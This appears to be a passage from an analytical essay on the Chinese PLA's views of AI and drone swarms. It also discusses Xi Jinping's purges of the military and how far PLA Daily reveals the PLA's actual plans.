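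Jiang says very little about AI, and mentions informatised and intelligentised warfare only as background to an argument for better cooperation between branches. Anyone who counted how often such terms appear in *PLA Daily* would overestimate how much its writers have thought about AI.

Other writers discuss swarms more directly. McCauley, a former American intelligence officer, analyses a *PLA Daily* article of 17 March 2026 in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*. The article is about winning through sheer numbers of drones, which would force an opponent to spend more on defences. McCauley presents this as a proposal by theorists, not settled policy. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) found in Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024 that military researchers were also studying how to defend against swarms, partly by following American work.

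The PLA's training is stronger evidence than any of these articles. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) reports that the PLA has made drone warfare part of its annual training requirements, whereas it might previously have held one-off exercises. Drone training then takes time from other training every year, which suggests a real commitment.

### Xi Jinping's hold over the PLA

These plans depend on the PLA carrying out its leaders' orders. In an article that the Takshashila Institution lists as *Xi's Power Base in the Communist Party Central Committee*, Kewalramani and Pardhi argued that Xi moved quickly to establish control of the military after becoming party leader in late 2012, then spent a decade reshaping it and building loyalty. Their examples are a 2014 political work conference at Gutian, an anti-corruption campaign that reached some of the highest-ranking officers, and major structural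 reforms.

In *Can Xi Jinping Control the PLA?*, Wuthnow thinks this authority has limits because Xi largely preserved the PLA's traditional autonomy from the party leadership, partly to persuade officers to accept the reforms. The two accounts are compatible, since Xi could have gained loyalty by leaving the generals alone in some matters.

Events since then have been more drastic than either account might suggest. In January 2026 China's top-ranking general, Zhang Youxia, came under investigation. *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), by ISW, an American think tank that studies wars, reports that purges have cut the Central Military Commission from seven members to two. Some analysts cited in Darbey's *Xi Jinping, the Chinese Military and the Struggle for Power* (2026) think Xi's urgency may mean he wanted to remove potential rivals. The purges show that Xi can dismiss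 almost anyone, but they also suggest that ten years of building loyalty had not produced a high command he trusted.

This matters for AI because adopting new technology usually requires officers who will admit when something doesn't work. ISW argues that the PLA's culture discourages innovation and any departure from high-level policy, and that this probably makes it harder for the PLA to learn from wars abroad. Xi has personally endorsed intelligentisation, so an officer who thinks it is overrated has little reason to say so, especially after the purges.

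### How far *PLA Daily* reveals China's plans

Pardhi's newsletter relies heavily on *PLA Daily*, so its value depends on the newspaper's purpose. According to ChinaTalk, few civilians read the PLA's publications, but they are important educational material for its members. An article on intelligentised warfare therefore suggests what the PLA wants its officers to think about. But it may not describe an official plan, just as the ambitious essays American officers publish in military journals are not all Pentagon plans.

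The newspaper is also a poor guide to what the PLA keeps secret. Editors of an official paper are unlikely to print a real war plan, and they know that foreign analysts read the paper. The fact that it doesn't cover a subject proves little, and a confident article may be partly meant to impress readers.

The way the PLA learns from other countries' wars is also somewhat circular. ISW argues that the PLA already believed in intelligentised warfare and had invested in drones and swarms before it judged recent conflicts. Its commentators often cite American operations as examples of successful uncrewed combat. The same lesson appearing in articles about each new war may therefore reflect the PLA's existing beliefs more than new evidence.

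The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), which has no visible byline and so can't count as Pardhi's view, is sceptical about the PLA's results with AI. It accepts that the PLA has had experimental successes but finds that it has demonstrated less than PLA writers expect. It argues that these writers often treat AI as a shortcut around a lack of combat experience, and that this may hide deeper problems in training, cooperation between services and campaign design. Pardhi and Gargeyas had also described technology as a way to compensate for weakness, but they mostly meant a smaller budget. AI might help with that, but it is much less likely to replace experience, because a model trained on exercises will learn whatever was unrealistic about them.

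*PLA Daily* has been most reliable on drones, where the parade and the new training requirements match its articles. There is less evidence about AI in command. The tools that Insikt Group described may help officers make decisions, but drafting intelligence reports is still far from the shared human and machine command that Chinese theorists expect.
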